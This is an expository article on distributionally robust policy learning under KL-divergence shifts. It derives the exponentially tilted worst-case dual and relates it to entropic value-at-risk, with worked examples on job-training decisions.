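# Distributionally robust policy learning with exponentially tilted worst-case objectives

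## Learning a decision rule from past decisions, and how deployment can differ

Distributionally robust policy learning is a family of statistical methods for choosing a decision rule from records of past decisions when the rule will be used on a population that may differ from the recorded one. The rule might assign drugs to patients, interest rates to borrowers or job training to people on welfare. Ordinary methods choose the rule with the lowest average loss in the recorded population. Robust methods choose the rule whose average loss is lowest in the worst case, where the worst case for a rule is the population within a stated distance of the recorded one that gives it the highest average loss. Much of the literature measures that distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The worst-case population is then the recorded one "exponentially tilted", or reweighted exponentially towards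 high losses.

*Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Mandal, 2026) traces the non-robust problem to Charles Manski's 2004 work on treatment rules. The robust version is more recent. *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Individualized Treatment Rules* (Mo, Qi and Liu, 2020) and *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (Blanchet, Si and colleagues, 2020) apply ideas from distributionally robust optimisation to rules for assigning treatments and offers. Distributionally robust optimisation is a branch of operations research concerned with minimising worst-case loss.

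### Logged data and potential outcomes

California's welfare-to-work programme, GAIN, assigned welfare recipients in six counties to job-training services. The original records cannot be shared publicly, so Mandal uses simulated data patterned on them. Each record holds a person's covariates $X$ (age, years of schooling, earlier earnings, sex, marital status), the action $A$ (1 for training, 0 for none) and the later employment outcome, written as a loss $L$ (1 for out of work, 0 for employed). A collection of such triples $(X_i, A_i, L_i)$ is called logged data.

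Every person has two potential outcomes: $L(1)$, the loss after training, and $L(0)$, the loss without it. The log records $L = L(A)$ but not the other outcome. This notation assumes that one person's training does not affect anyone else's loss, a condition Kallus (2019) calls non-interference in *More Efficient Policy Learning via Optimal Retargeting*. The condition would fail if trainees competed for the same few jobs.

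A policy $\pi$ maps covariates to an action. Its expected loss is $E_P[L(\pi(X))]$, where $P$ is the joint distribution of the covariates and the potential outcomes. $P$ does not include how the caseworkers made the old decisions. Their habits matter only because they determine which potential outcome was logged, but that is enough to make a naive comparison of actions misleading. Zhou, Athey and Wager (2018) give a medical example in *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning*, where sicker patients tend to get the more aggressive treatment, so patients who had it may do worse even where the treatment helps.

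### Three assumptions

*Unconfoundedness* means that, given the covariates, the choice of action is independent of the potential outcomes: $(L(0), L(1)) \perp A \mid X$. Among people with the same recorded covariates, the assignment is then as good as random, as *Robust Offline Policy Learning with Observational Data from Multiple Sources* (2024) puts it. Suppose that caseworkers judged each applicant's motivation in an interview, wrote nothing down, and sent the motivated ones to training. Trainees would then find work more often even if the training had no effect, and more data of the same kind would not remove this bias. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, point out that the data then no longer identify the effect of an action, and that methods that assume unconfoundedness lose their guarantees. Robustness to shift does not fix this because, as Mandal notes,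 unmeasured confounding centres the set of candidate populations in the wrong place, so the optimisation protects against the wrong populations.

*Overlap* means that every kind of person had a real chance of receiving every action. Formally, the propensity $e(a\mid x)$, which is the probability that the old decision-maker took action $a$ for covariates $x$, must satisfy $e(a\mid x) \ge \eta$ for some $\eta > 0$. If no one over 55 ever went to training, the log contains no evidence about trained 60-year-olds, and a regression can only extrapolate to them from younger people. Propensities near zero are also a problem. At a propensity of 0.01, one record has to stand for a hundred people, and *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) identifies this weak overlap as a primary source of high variance.

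Kallus notes that richer covariates make unconfoundedness more believable but overlap worse, because similar people who received different treatments become harder to find. In *Policy learning "without" overlap*, Jin and colleagues (2022) observe that uniform overlap often fails in practice, and that the usual fix of capping extreme weights can introduce considerable bias. Their alternative needs overlap only for the best policy's actions, though the analyst must know the propensities.

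*Bounded losses* means $0 \le L(a) \le M$ for some constant $M$. This assumption is mostly a convenience for ordinary averages, but it matters more in the robust problem because the worst-case objective involves the average of $\exp(L/\alpha)$ for a positive number $\alpha$. If very large losses are not rare enough, that average is infinite for every $\alpha$, and so is the worst-case loss. This might happen with hospital bills, but not with employment status. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025) remark in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* that a sub-Gaussian condition, meaning tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, can replace the bound.

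### Inverse-propensity weighting

Given these assumptions, the log of one decision-maker's choices is enough to estimate the loss of a different policy. The device is to keep only the records in which the logged action agrees with the policy, and to divide each loss by the propensity of that action:

$$E\left[\frac{1\{A=\pi(X)\}\,L}{e(A\mid X)}\,\Big|\,X\right] = \frac{e(\pi(X)\mid X)}{e(\pi(X)\mid X)}\;E\big[L(\pi(X))\mid X,\,A=\pi(X)\big]$$

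$$= E\big[L(\pi(X))\mid X\big].$$

Agreement happens with probability $e(\pi(X)\mid X)$, which is also the denominator, so the two cancel; overlap keeps them away from zero. Unconfoundedness then allows one to drop the condition $A=\pi(X)$. Averaging over $X$ gives $E_P[L(\pi(X))]$, and the sample version is

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{1\{A_i=\pi(X_i)\}\,L_i}{e(A_i\mid X_i)}.$$

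The table lists four invented records from an office that sent people to training with probability 0.8 if they had at least 12 years of schooling, and 0.5 otherwise. The last two columns show what each record contributes to the estimates for two policies.

| Record | Schooling | Action taken | Its propensity | Loss | Train if schooling ≥ 12 | Train nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 years | training | 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 | 0 |
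| 2 | 12 years | none | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 years | none | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 years | training | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | | | 0.31 | 1.25 |

Records 1 and 3 agree with the 12-year rule. Their unweighted average loss is 0.5, but it overrepresents people with more schooling, whose logged action agrees with the rule 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the others. Weighting corrects the imbalance and gives 0.31. The estimate for training nobody is 1.25, which is impossible for an unemployment rate. The formula is correct on average over many samples, but here one person with a propensity of 0.2 has a weight of 5. Blanchet and colleagues divide by the average weight to make the estimate more stable, which changes the two estimates to 0.38 and 0.71.

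In a randomised trial the analyst knows $e$. In most other logs the analyst has to estimate it, and errors in the estimate cause errors in $\hat V$. Doubly robust estimators reduce these errors by adding a regression for the outcome. "Robust" here means robust to estimation error, not to a change in the population.

### The policy class

Ordinary policy learning minimizes $\hat V(\pi)$ over a set $\Pi$ of permitted policies, called the policy class. Common choices are shallow decision trees and linear score thresholds. Zhou and colleagues give practical reasons for restricting the class: a budget may cap how many people can be treated, fairness may rule out some distinctions, and many institutions need a rule simple enough to audit. Kallus gives an example in which the analyst needs race and ethnicity to adjust for confounding but may want a policy that ignores them.

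With enough data, the learned policy performs nearly as well as the best one in $\Pi$ on the population $P$ that produced the log, but this guarantee does not extend to other populations.

### Covariate shift and outcome shift

Let $Q$ be the distribution at deployment. It can differ from $P$ in who turns up, in how they respond, or in both.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the covariates $X$ while the distribution of outcomes given $X$ stays the same. Clinical trials routinely produce it because their entry criteria select patients who do not represent the people a doctor will later treat. Mo and colleagues study such a shift in ACTG 175, an AIDS trial, by testing how well a learned rule carries over to the subgroup of female patients.

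Outcome shift, or concept drift, is a change in the distribution of outcomes given covariates and action. In a hypothetical example from Blanchet and colleagues, young, well-educated customers in the United States pay for cloud storage, while the same segment in an emerging market with different privacy rules prefers flash drives. The shift can also happen over time in a single market. A bank that sets mortgage rates today collects the payments over decades, and how borrowers repay may change in that time.

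In Mandal's simulation, the benefit of job training rises with schooling in the three training counties (Riverside, San Diego and Tulare). The relation is reversed in the three test counties (Alameda, Butte and Los Angeles), where job training harms people with more schooling. A rule that sends graduates to job training would do well in Riverside and badly in Alameda, even if the two counties were carefully matched on age and schooling. This reversal is a stress test because it falls outside the guarantee of Mandal's robust objective, which varies only the covariates and holds the treatment effect fixed.

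Covariate shift is also easier to learn about beforehand than outcome shift. Wang and colleagues point out that covariates from the new setting are often available before any decision is made there, so an analyst can estimate how they have changed and reweight the old records to match. Outcome shift cannot be estimated from these covariates. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, add that outcome shift is undefined at covariate values that never occur in training, because the training distribution does not determine how outcomes depend on covariates there.

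### When only the population changes

Covariate shift need not change which policy is best. If a training program helps people of type $x$, it helps them whether they make up 5% of the population or 50%. Mo and colleagues show that when every rule is permitted, the policy that picks the better action for each $x$ is optimal under any reweighting of the covariates. Kallus shows that the same holds for a restricted class if it contains such a policy.

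A restricted class usually contains no policy that is best for everyone, so a policy must trade some people off against others. Suppose training cuts the loss of younger recipients by 0.2 and raises that of older ones by 0.3, and the office must train either everyone or no one. If 70% of recipients are younger, training everyone changes the average loss by $-0.14 + 0.09 = -0.05$, so the office should train everyone. If the two groups are equal in size and the effects of training stay the same, the change is $-0.10 + 0.15 = +0.05$, so the office should train no one.

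Rare groups are the other reason, and this one applies even when the policy class is unrestricted. Blanchet and colleagues give the example of educated women over 50 in rural areas. An old market may have had too few of them to learn the right recommendation, and the mistake adds little to the average loss there. If the wrong action adds 0.3 to each person's loss, the average loss rises by 0.006 when the group is 2% of the population and by 0.09 when it is 30%. Mandal finds the same pattern in an error bound for populations that differ in their mix of known groups. When the estimates improve with sample size at the same rate in every group, the smallest groups dominate the part of the bound that comes from estimating outcomes and propensities, and collecting more data from those groups directly reduces it.

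### Measuring the size of a shift

The KL divergence of $Q$ from $P$ is the average, under $Q$, of the log of the probability ratio:

$$KL(Q\,\|\,P) = E_Q\left[\log\frac{dQ}{dP}\right].$$

It is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Let $P$ be a fair coin and $Q$ a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. Then, with natural logarithms,

$$KL(Q\,\|\,P) = 0.8\log\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.193.$$

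Swapping the coins gives about 0.223, so the order matters, and here the deployment distribution always comes first. A two-headed coin is at distance $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ from a fair one, but a fair coin is infinitely far from a two-headed one, because only the fair coin can land tails. A finite KL bound therefore excludes any deployment population with kinds of people or outcomes that had probability zero in training. This avoids the difficulty that Chen and Xia describe, but leaves such deployments without protection.

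KL divergence also splits neatly along the line between the two shifts. Mo and colleagues write the ratio $dQ/dP$ as a ratio for the covariates times a ratio for the potential outcomes given the covariates. Taking logs turns the product into a sum, and averaging under $Q$ gives the chain rule:

$$KL(Q\,\|\,P) = KL(Q_X\,\|\,P_X) + E_{Q_X}\big[KL(Q_{L\mid X}\,\|\,P_{L\mid X})\big],$$

where $L$ in the subscripts stands for all the potential outcomes together. The total divergence is the divergence of the covariates plus the average divergence of the outcomes given covariates, with the average taken over the new population. The coins can serve again. If the share of younger recipients goes from 50% to 80%, the covariate part is 0.193. If the probability of unemployment among the younger also goes from 50% to 80%, whatever the action, and the older see no change, the outcome part is $0.8 \times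 0.193 \approx 0.154$, and the total is 0.347.

An analyst who knew the new population $Q$ could learn a policy for it directly, but with no information about $Q$ could not guarantee how any policy would perform there. Blanchet and colleagues start from the usual case between these extremes, where nobody can tell in which direction $Q$ will differ from $P$, but past differences between regions give some idea of how far. The problem is then to choose a policy knowing only that $KL(Q\,\|\,P) \le \delta$.

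## The worst-case objective and its one-variable dual

Let $L(\pi)$ stand for $L(\pi(X))$, the loss of a randomly drawn person under policy $\pi$. The worst-case loss of $\pi$ at radius $\delta$ is

$$R_\delta(\pi) = \sup\big\{E_Q[L(\pi)] : KL(Q\,\|\,P) \le \delta\big\},$$

where the supremum is the highest value that the expected loss reaches or approaches within the set. The robust policy is the one in $\Pi$ with the smallest $R_\delta(\pi)$. At $\delta = 0$ the set contains only $P$, and the problem is ordinary policy learning. Each policy has its own worst distribution, because a population that is bad for one policy may be harmless for another.

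A small example will serve for the whole section. There are two actions and no covariates. Action A always loses 0.5. Action B loses 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses nothing, so its mean loss is 0.4 and an ordinary method chooses it. No change in the population can affect A. For B, a candidate population is just a new probability $q$ of the bad outcome, and the worst-case loss is the largest $q$ that satisfies

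$$q\log\frac{q}{0.4} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{0.6} \le \delta.$$

At $\delta = 0.1$ the largest such $q$ is about 0.622. This exceeds 0.5, so the robust choice is A, although B has the lower mean loss. The choice switches at a radius of about 0.020, where B's worst-case loss equals 0.5. We get this radius by substituting $q = 0.5$ into the left-hand side.

A KL constraint lets the probabilities of rare outcomes grow by larger factors than those of common ones. At $\delta = 0.1$, a probability of 0.4 can rise to 0.622, a factor of about 1.6, while a probability of 0.01 can rise to about 0.08, a factor of about 8. Outcomes with probability zero stay at zero, however large their loss. When Ganguly and Křetínský (2026) raised the loss of one such outcome from 50 to 1000 in *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, the KL worst case did not change.

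In the example, finding the worst distribution means finding one number. With covariates and many possible losses, $Q$ has one unknown for each kind of record, and infinitely many if any variable is continuous. Duality reduces this larger problem to one unknown.

### An upper bound for every α

The derivation starts from the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. For any function $f$ with $E_P[e^f]$ finite, and any $Q$ at a finite divergence from $P$,

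$$E_Q[f] \le \log E_P[e^f] + KL(Q\,\|\,P).$$

To prove it, define a new distribution $P_f$ by reweighting $P$ in proportion to $e^f$, so that $dP_f/dP = e^f/E_P[e^f]$. The divergence of $Q$ from $P_f$ is then

$$KL(Q\,\|\,P_f) = E_Q\left[\log\frac{dQ}{dP} - \log\frac{dP_f}{dP}\right] = KL(Q\,\|\,P) - E_Q[f] + \log E_P[e^f].$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and rearranging gives the inequality. It holds with equality only when $Q = P_f$.

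Now take $f = L/\alpha$ for some positive number $\alpha$, writing $L$ for $L(\pi)$, and multiply through by $\alpha$. For every $Q$ in the uncertainty set,

$$E_Q[L] \le \alpha\log E_P[e^{L/\alpha}] + \alpha\,KL(Q\,\|\,P) \le \alpha\log E_P[e^{L/\alpha}] + \alpha\delta.$$

The expression on the right does not contain $Q$. Any positive $\alpha$ therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, even a badly chosen one. For action B at $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is 0.684 with $\alpha = 0.5$, 0.623 with $\alpha = 1$ and 0.661 with $\alpha = 2$. The natural thing to do is to take the lowest:

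$$R_\delta(\pi) \le \inf_{\alpha\ge 0}\left\{\alpha\log E_P\big[e^{L(\pi)/\alpha}\big] + \alpha\delta\right\}.$$

The same expression comes out of a Lagrangian, the standard device for replacing a constraint with a price. Suppose that, instead of forbidding divergences above $\delta$, one charges $\alpha$ for each unit above it and refunds $\alpha$ for each unit below:

$$E_Q[L] - \alpha\big(KL(Q\,\|\,P) - \delta\big).$$

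By the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, the maximum of this penalised objective over all $Q$ is the expression in braces. A larger multiplier on the divergence penalises shifts more heavily, so the maximising $Q$ stays closer to $P$. Minimising over the multiplier gives the dual problem. The derivation so far establishes weak duality, meaning that the dual value is at least as large as the worst-case loss. Strong duality means that the two are equal.

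### The tilted distribution attains the bound

Both inequalities in the chain above have to become equalities for some $Q$. For the Donsker–Varadhan step, $Q$ must be the exponentially tilted distribution

$$\frac{dP_\alpha}{dP} = \frac{e^{L/\alpha}}{E_P[e^{L/\alpha}]}.$$

The other step requires $KL(P_\alpha\,\|\,P) = \delta$. The proof therefore comes down to whether some $\alpha$ tilts $P$ by exactly the permitted amount.

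Let $t = 1/\alpha$ be the tilt and let $K(t) = \log E_P[e^{tL}]$. The first two derivatives of $K$ are the mean and the variance of the loss under the tilted distribution, and the divergence is

$$KL(P_\alpha\,\|\,P) = tK'(t) - K(t).$$

Its derivative with respect to $t$ is $tK''(t)$, which is $t$ times a variance and so cannot be negative. As the tilt increases from zero, the divergence rises continuously from zero, and the tilted distribution piles up on the largest possible loss, $L_{\max}$. If that loss has probability $\kappa$ under $P$, the divergence approaches $\log(1/\kappa)$. If no single largest loss has positive probability, it grows without limit. For any $\delta$ below $\log(1/\kappa)$, some tilt therefore has divergence exactly $\delta$. That tilted distribution belongs to the uncertainty set, and its mean loss equals the upper bound, so

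$$R_\delta(\pi) = \inf_{\alpha\ge 0}\left\{\alpha\log E_P\big[e^{L(\pi)/\alpha}\big] + \alpha\delta\right\}.$$

The case $\delta \ge \log(1/\kappa)$ needs a separate argument, given below.

For action B at $\delta = 0.1$, the minimising value is $\alpha \approx 1.106$, so a loss of 1 gets $e^{1/1.106} \approx 2.469$ times the weight of a loss of 0. The average weight is $0.4 \times 2.469 + 0.6 \approx 1.588$. Dividing each weight by this average makes the bad outcome 1.555 times as likely as before and the good outcome 0.630 times as likely, so the probability of the bad outcome becomes $0.4 \times 1.555 \approx 0.622$. The dual gives the same number, $1.106 \times \log 1.588 + 1.106 \times 0.1 \approx 0.511 + 0.111 = 0.622$.

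The minimising $\alpha$ is also the derivative of the worst-case loss $R_\delta(\pi)$ with respect to the radius $\delta$. At $\delta = 0.1$, increasing the radius by 0.01 therefore adds about 0.011 to B's worst-case loss.

The tilt depends on a person's record only through the loss under $\pi$, but it reweights whole records. If older trainees tend to have high losses, tilting produces an older population. However, Blanchet and colleagues show that potential outcomes that are independent of each other given the covariates remain so under the worst-case distribution.

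### Where the result comes from

Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proved strong duality for losses that may be discrete or continuous, bounded or unbounded. They took the ratio $w = dQ/dP$ as the unknown. The expected loss is then $E_P[wL]$, which is linear in $w$, and the divergence is $E_P[w\log w]$, which is convex in $w$. With a price $\alpha$ on divergence and a multiplier $\lambda$ for the requirement that $w$ average to 1, they set the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero:

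$$L - \alpha(\log w + 1) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $w$ gives a constant times $e^{L/\alpha}$, which is the exponential tilt again. Hu and Hong note that the formula is older. Hansen and Sargent used it in 2008 to penalise misspecified models in robust control. They guessed the solution and then verified it.

Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2011), in *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities*, whose journal version appeared in 2013, treated a whole family of divergences for problems with finitely many outcomes. Their method uses the convex conjugate, a transform of the function that defines the divergence. For KL the conjugate is $e^s - 1$, and the corresponding dual has an extra unknown $c$:

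$$\inf_{\alpha\ge 0,\;c}\left\{c + \alpha\delta + \alpha\,E_P\big[e^{(L-c)/\alpha} - 1\big]\right\}.$$

Setting the derivative in $c$ to zero gives $c = \alpha\log E_P[e^{L/\alpha}]$. The last term then vanishes and the one-variable formula is left.

Neither of these works involves logged decisions. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning in Offline Contextual Bandits*, made that connection, taking the duality from Hu and Hong. The original definition of $R_\delta(\pi)$ asks for an average under a population that nobody has sampled, whereas the dual contains only an average under $P$. Inverse-propensity weighting can estimate that average from the log, with $e^{L/\alpha}$ in the place of $L$:

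$$E_P\big[e^{L(\pi)/\alpha}\big] = E\left[\frac{1\{A=\pi(X)\}\,e^{L/\alpha}}{e(A\mid X)}\right].$$

Blanchet and colleagues built a theory of policy learning on this formula in their longer article. For a fixed policy, the dual objective is convex in $\alpha$, so a one-dimensional numerical search finds the minimum.

### When the worst outcome is common

If $\delta \ge \log(1/\kappa)$, no positive $\alpha$ is optimal. Concentrating $P$ on the event where the loss is largest, which has probability $\kappa$, gives a distribution with divergence $\log(1/\kappa)$ from $P$. This distribution is within the radius, so the worst-case loss is $L_{\max}$.

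The dual gives the same answer if we define its value at $\alpha = 0$ as $L_{\max}$, the limit of the formula as $\alpha$ shrinks to zero. Its slope there is $\log\kappa + \delta$. If the slope is negative, increasing $\alpha$ slightly from zero lowers the bound. Otherwise, the minimum is at zero because the dual is convex. Hu and Hong show that $\alpha = 0$ is optimal exactly when the largest loss is finite and has probability at least $e^{-\delta}$.

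That probability is 0.905 at $\delta = 0.1$, 0.607 at $\delta = 0.5$ and 0.368 at $\delta = 1$. Action B reaches the boundary at $\delta = \log 2.5 \approx 0.916$. Beyond it, the worst case for B is certain loss, and raising the radius has no effect. If every policy in the class has reached its boundary with the same $L_{\max}$, the objective is equal for all of them. Losses with a continuous distribution, such as hospital costs, never reach the boundary, because no single value has positive probability.

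Action A is at the boundary, $\alpha = 0$, for every radius because its worst outcome has probability 1. Every distribution in the set gives A a loss of 0.5, so several distributions can produce the same worst-case loss. Blanchet and colleagues state that the worst distribution is unique for $\alpha = 0$ as well as for positive $\alpha$, but uniqueness is guaranteed only when $\alpha$ is positive.

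### Losses with heavy tails

The assumption of bounded losses rules out an infinite worst case, which heavy tails would otherwise cause at any radius. Let $p$ be the probability under $P$ of a loss of at least $\ell$. Mix the training population with a small share $\varepsilon$ of people drawn only from that group. The convexity of KL divergence implies that the mixture is at a distance of at most $\varepsilon\log(1/p)$ from $P$, so a share of $\delta/\log(1/p)$ stays within the radius. That share raises the mean loss by at least

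$$\frac{\delta}{\log(1/p)}\,\big(\ell - E_P[L]\big).$$

If the tail of the distribution is exponential, $\log(1/p)$ grows in proportion to $\ell$ and this quantity stays finite. If the tail is heavier, $\log(1/p)$ grows more slowly than $\ell$, and a large enough $\ell$ makes the increase as large as one likes. Hu and Hong prove that a light right tail is both necessary and sufficient for a finite worst case. If costs are log-normal, for example, every policy has an infinite worst-case loss at any positive radius. An analyst can cap the costs, but the worst-case loss then depends on the cap.

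### Small radii and the preference for low variance

For small $\delta$ the worst-case loss has a simple approximation. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ be the mean and variance of the loss under $P$. For small $t$,

$$K(t) = \mu t + \tfrac12\sigma^2t^2 + \dots$$

With $t = 1/\alpha$, the dual objective is $K(t)/t + \delta/t$, which is approximately

$$\mu + \tfrac12\sigma^2t + \frac{\delta}{t}.$$

A larger tilt raises the middle term and lowers the last one. The two balance at $t = \sqrt{2\delta}/\sigma$, or $\alpha = \sigma/\sqrt{2\delta}$, and substituting gives

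$$R_\delta(\pi) \approx \mu + \sqrt{2\delta\,\sigma^2}.$$

For action B the variance is $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$, so at $\delta = 0.1$ the approximation is $0.4 + \sqrt{0.048} \approx 0.619$, compared with an exact value of 0.622. The approximate $\alpha$ is 1.095, compared with an exact value of 1.106. Si and colleagues print the small-radius formula as $\alpha \approx \sqrt{\sigma^2/\delta}$, which would give 1.549 here. This omits a factor of 2, and the correct formula is $\alpha \approx \sqrt{\sigma^2/(2\delta)}$.

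For a normally distributed loss, the approximation is exact at every radius. Hu and Hong show that the worst-case distribution is then also normal, with the same variance and a mean higher by $\sigma\sqrt{2\delta}$. The table gives exact and approximate values for action B.

| Radius δ | Minimising α | Worst-case loss of B | Approximation | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.400 | 0.400 | B |
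| 0.01 | 3.51 | 0.470 | 0.469 | B |
| 0.0204 | 2.47 | 0.500 | 0.499 | tie |
| 0.1 | 1.106 | 0.622 | 0.619 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.418 | 0.880 | 0.890 | A |
| 0.916 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.063 | A |

The approximation is close up to $\delta = 0.5$, but by the boundary it has risen above 1, which no population could produce.

The worst-case loss grows with the square root of the radius, so the first small increase in $\delta$ matters most. Going from 0 to 0.01 adds 0.070 to B's worst-case loss, and a radius ten times as large adds only about three times as much. *Statistical Limit Theorems in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) uses a rescaling that shows why, with the ratio $dQ/dP$ written as $1 + \sqrt{\delta}\,\Delta$, where $\Delta$ averages to zero. The divergence is then about $\delta E_P[\Delta^2]/2$, so the constraint requires $E_P[\Delta^2] \le 2$. The increase in the mean loss is $\sqrt\delta$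 times the covariance of $L$ with $\Delta$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that covariance is at most $\sqrt2\,\sigma$. Moving a small amount of probability therefore increases the divergence in proportion to the square of that amount, but raises the loss in proportion to the amount itself.

The reweighting that attains this maximum is nearly linear in the loss, with $dQ/dP \approx 1 + (L-\mu)/\alpha$. For B, the linear weights are 1.548 on the bad outcome and 0.635 on the good one, close to the exact 1.555 and 0.630. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) describes the small-radius worst case using a second-order expansion of the conjugate, which for KL is $e^s - 1 \approx s + s^2/2$. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves a leading-order expansion of the worst case for bounded losses and a broad class of divergences that satisfy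 a smoothness condition.

The formula shows why the robust objective favours actions with low variance. Reweighting a population changes the average loss only if people in it have different losses. Under A everyone has the same loss, so reweighting has no effect, whereas under B losses differ by a full unit, so a modest change in proportions moves the mean substantially. *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (2017) makes the same connection for reward maximisation, where the robust problem at small radii is almost the same as trading off the mean of the reward against its variance.

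The approximation also gives a quick estimate of when the choice flips. An action with a lower mean but a higher standard deviation loses its advantage at about

$$\delta \approx \frac12\left(\frac{\text{difference in means}}{\text{difference in standard deviations}}\right)^2.$$

For A and B, this gives $\tfrac12(0.1/0.490)^2 \approx 0.021$, close to the exact value of 0.020. A mean advantage that is small relative to the difference in spread disappears at a very small radius.

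### Why the variance formula is not a substitute

Minimising $\mu + \sqrt{2\delta\,\sigma^2}$ instead of the exact worst-case loss can give perverse results, because variance counts unusually low losses as well as high ones. Compare an action that always loses 1 with an action that loses 1 with probability 0.85 and nothing otherwise. The second action never loses more than the first. At $\delta = 0.1$, however, the variance formula gives the second action $0.85 + 0.160 = 1.010$, so minimising it selects the certain loss of 1. The exact worst-case loss of the second action is 0.980, which is below 1 and so ranks the two correctly.

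*Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) contrasts the robust objective, which penalises only the downside, with a variance penalty. The difference also matters for computation, since a variance penalty can make a convex problem non-convex, while the robust objective stays convex whenever the loss is convex in the decision. This advantage is less useful for decision trees and other discrete policy classes, which are not convex.

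The asymmetry appears in the next term of the small-radius expansion, $\delta\,m_3/(3\sigma^2)$, where $m_3$ is the third central moment of the loss. This term is positive when the loss has a long upper tail. If two policies have equal mean and variance, but one has rare large losses and the other has rare large savings, the first therefore has the higher worst-case loss at small radii. *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* likewise finds that such features of the distribution matter, but less than the mean and variance when the radius is small.

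### Only the distribution of the loss matters

The dual depends on the policy only through $E_P[e^{L(\pi)/\alpha}]$. Two policies whose losses have the same distribution under $P$ therefore have the same worst-case loss at every radius, even if those losses fall on different people.

Suppose that 40% of recipients are younger. Under one policy, every younger person is out of work and every older person finds a job. Under another, everyone has a 40% chance of being out of work, whatever their age. Both policies have a worst-case loss of 0.622 at $\delta = 0.1$. The worst distribution for the first policy has more younger people, which is a pure covariate shift, while the worst distribution for the second has the same age mix but a higher chance of being out of work at every age, which is a pure outcome shift. The objective is the same for both policies even when the analyst has good reason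 to think that only one of these shifts could happen.

If every loss is 0 or 1, the worst-case loss depends only on the probability of a loss of 1, and it rises with that probability until the worst-case loss reaches 1. Hu and Hong conclude that minimising the worst-case probability of a bad event leads to the same decision as minimising its ordinary probability, except when the radius is so large that every decision has a worst-case probability of 1. An office that records only whether people found work would therefore choose the same policy with this objective as without it. The flip in the two-action example depends on A losing exactly 0.5 every time. If A instead had a loss of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, its worst-case loss at $\delta = 0.1$ would be 0.720, and B would remain the better choice.

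This is a limitation for medicine and social programmes, where outcomes are often binary. With binary outcomes, the robust objective still gives a more cautious estimate of the loss but not a more cautious policy. The result does not apply to objectives that let only the covariates shift, because those use each person's average loss given the covariates, which can be anything between 0 and 1.

### Entropic value-at-risk

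Financial mathematics has the same quantity under another name. Ahmadi-Javid (2012), in *Entropic Value-at-Risk*, introduced a measure of risk that starts from a tail probability and makes no initial reference to changing populations. The Chernoff inequality bounds the probability of a loss of at least $c$:

$$P(L \ge c) \le e^{-c/\alpha}\,E_P[e^{L/\alpha}].$$

Fix a level $\zeta$ between 0 and 1 and ask for which $c$ the right-hand side equals $\zeta$. Taking logs gives $c = \alpha\log E_P[e^{L/\alpha}] - \alpha\log\zeta$. The entropic value-at-risk, or EVaR, is the lowest such $c$ over all positive $\alpha$:

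$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\zeta(L) = \inf_{\alpha>0}\left\{\alpha\log E_P[e^{L/\alpha}] - \alpha\log\zeta\right\}.$$

With $\zeta = e^{-\delta}$, this is exactly the dual of the worst-case loss. *Entropic Risk-Averse Generalized Momentum Methods (2022)* describes EVaR as the worst-case expectation over distributions within KL divergence $\log(1/\zeta)$ of $P$. Ahmadi-Javid first gave this representation for bounded losses, and an addendum in the same journal issue extends it to all losses for which $E_P[e^{tL}]$ is finite for every $t$.

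EVaR is an upper bound on two more familiar risk measures, value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk. Value-at-risk is the smallest loss that people exceed with probability at most $\zeta$, and conditional value-at-risk is the average loss among the worst-off share $\zeta$. For action B at $\delta = 0.1$, $\zeta \approx 0.905$. The value-at-risk is 0 because fewer than 90.5% of people lose anything, the conditional value-at-risk is $0.4/0.905 \approx 0.442$, and the EVaR is 0.622.

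The translation also shows that the two fields usually use very different settings. A level of 0.05, common in finance, corresponds to a radius of about 3.0. For action B, any radius above 0.916 already makes loss certain in the worst case, so under the financial convention the worst case would not reflect the original probabilities at all. A radius of 0.1 corresponds to a level of 0.905, where the tail bound is almost uninformative. It guarantees only that at most 90.5% of people lose 0.622 or more, when in fact 40% do. At small radii, the useful interpretation is the worst-case average.

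Ahmadi-Javid proved that EVaR is a coherent risk measure, which means it has four properties. Raising losses never lowers the risk. Adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to the risk. Multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies the risk by that number. The risk of a sum of two losses is at most the sum of their risks. EVaR has these properties because it is the highest of a set of averages $E_Q[L]$, each average has them, and taking the highest preserves them. In policy learning, the ranking of policies at a fixed radius therefore does not depend on whether the analyst measures losses in dollars or thousands of dollars. The minimising $\alpha$ has the same units as the loss and scales with it.

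The worst-case loss depends only on the distribution of the loss. Ahmadi-Javid also proved a converse, that two losses with the same EVaR at all levels have the same distribution. A graph of a policy's worst-case loss against the radius therefore determines the distribution of its losses, but not which people bear them.

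## Fixing the tilt, and using other distances

The KL dual searches for $\alpha$ separately for each policy. A simpler objective fixes the tilt $t = 1/\alpha$ in advance and uses it for all of them. The term $\alpha\delta$ is then a constant, and dropping it leaves

$$\rho_t(\pi) = \frac1t\log E_P\big[e^{tL(\pi)}\big].$$

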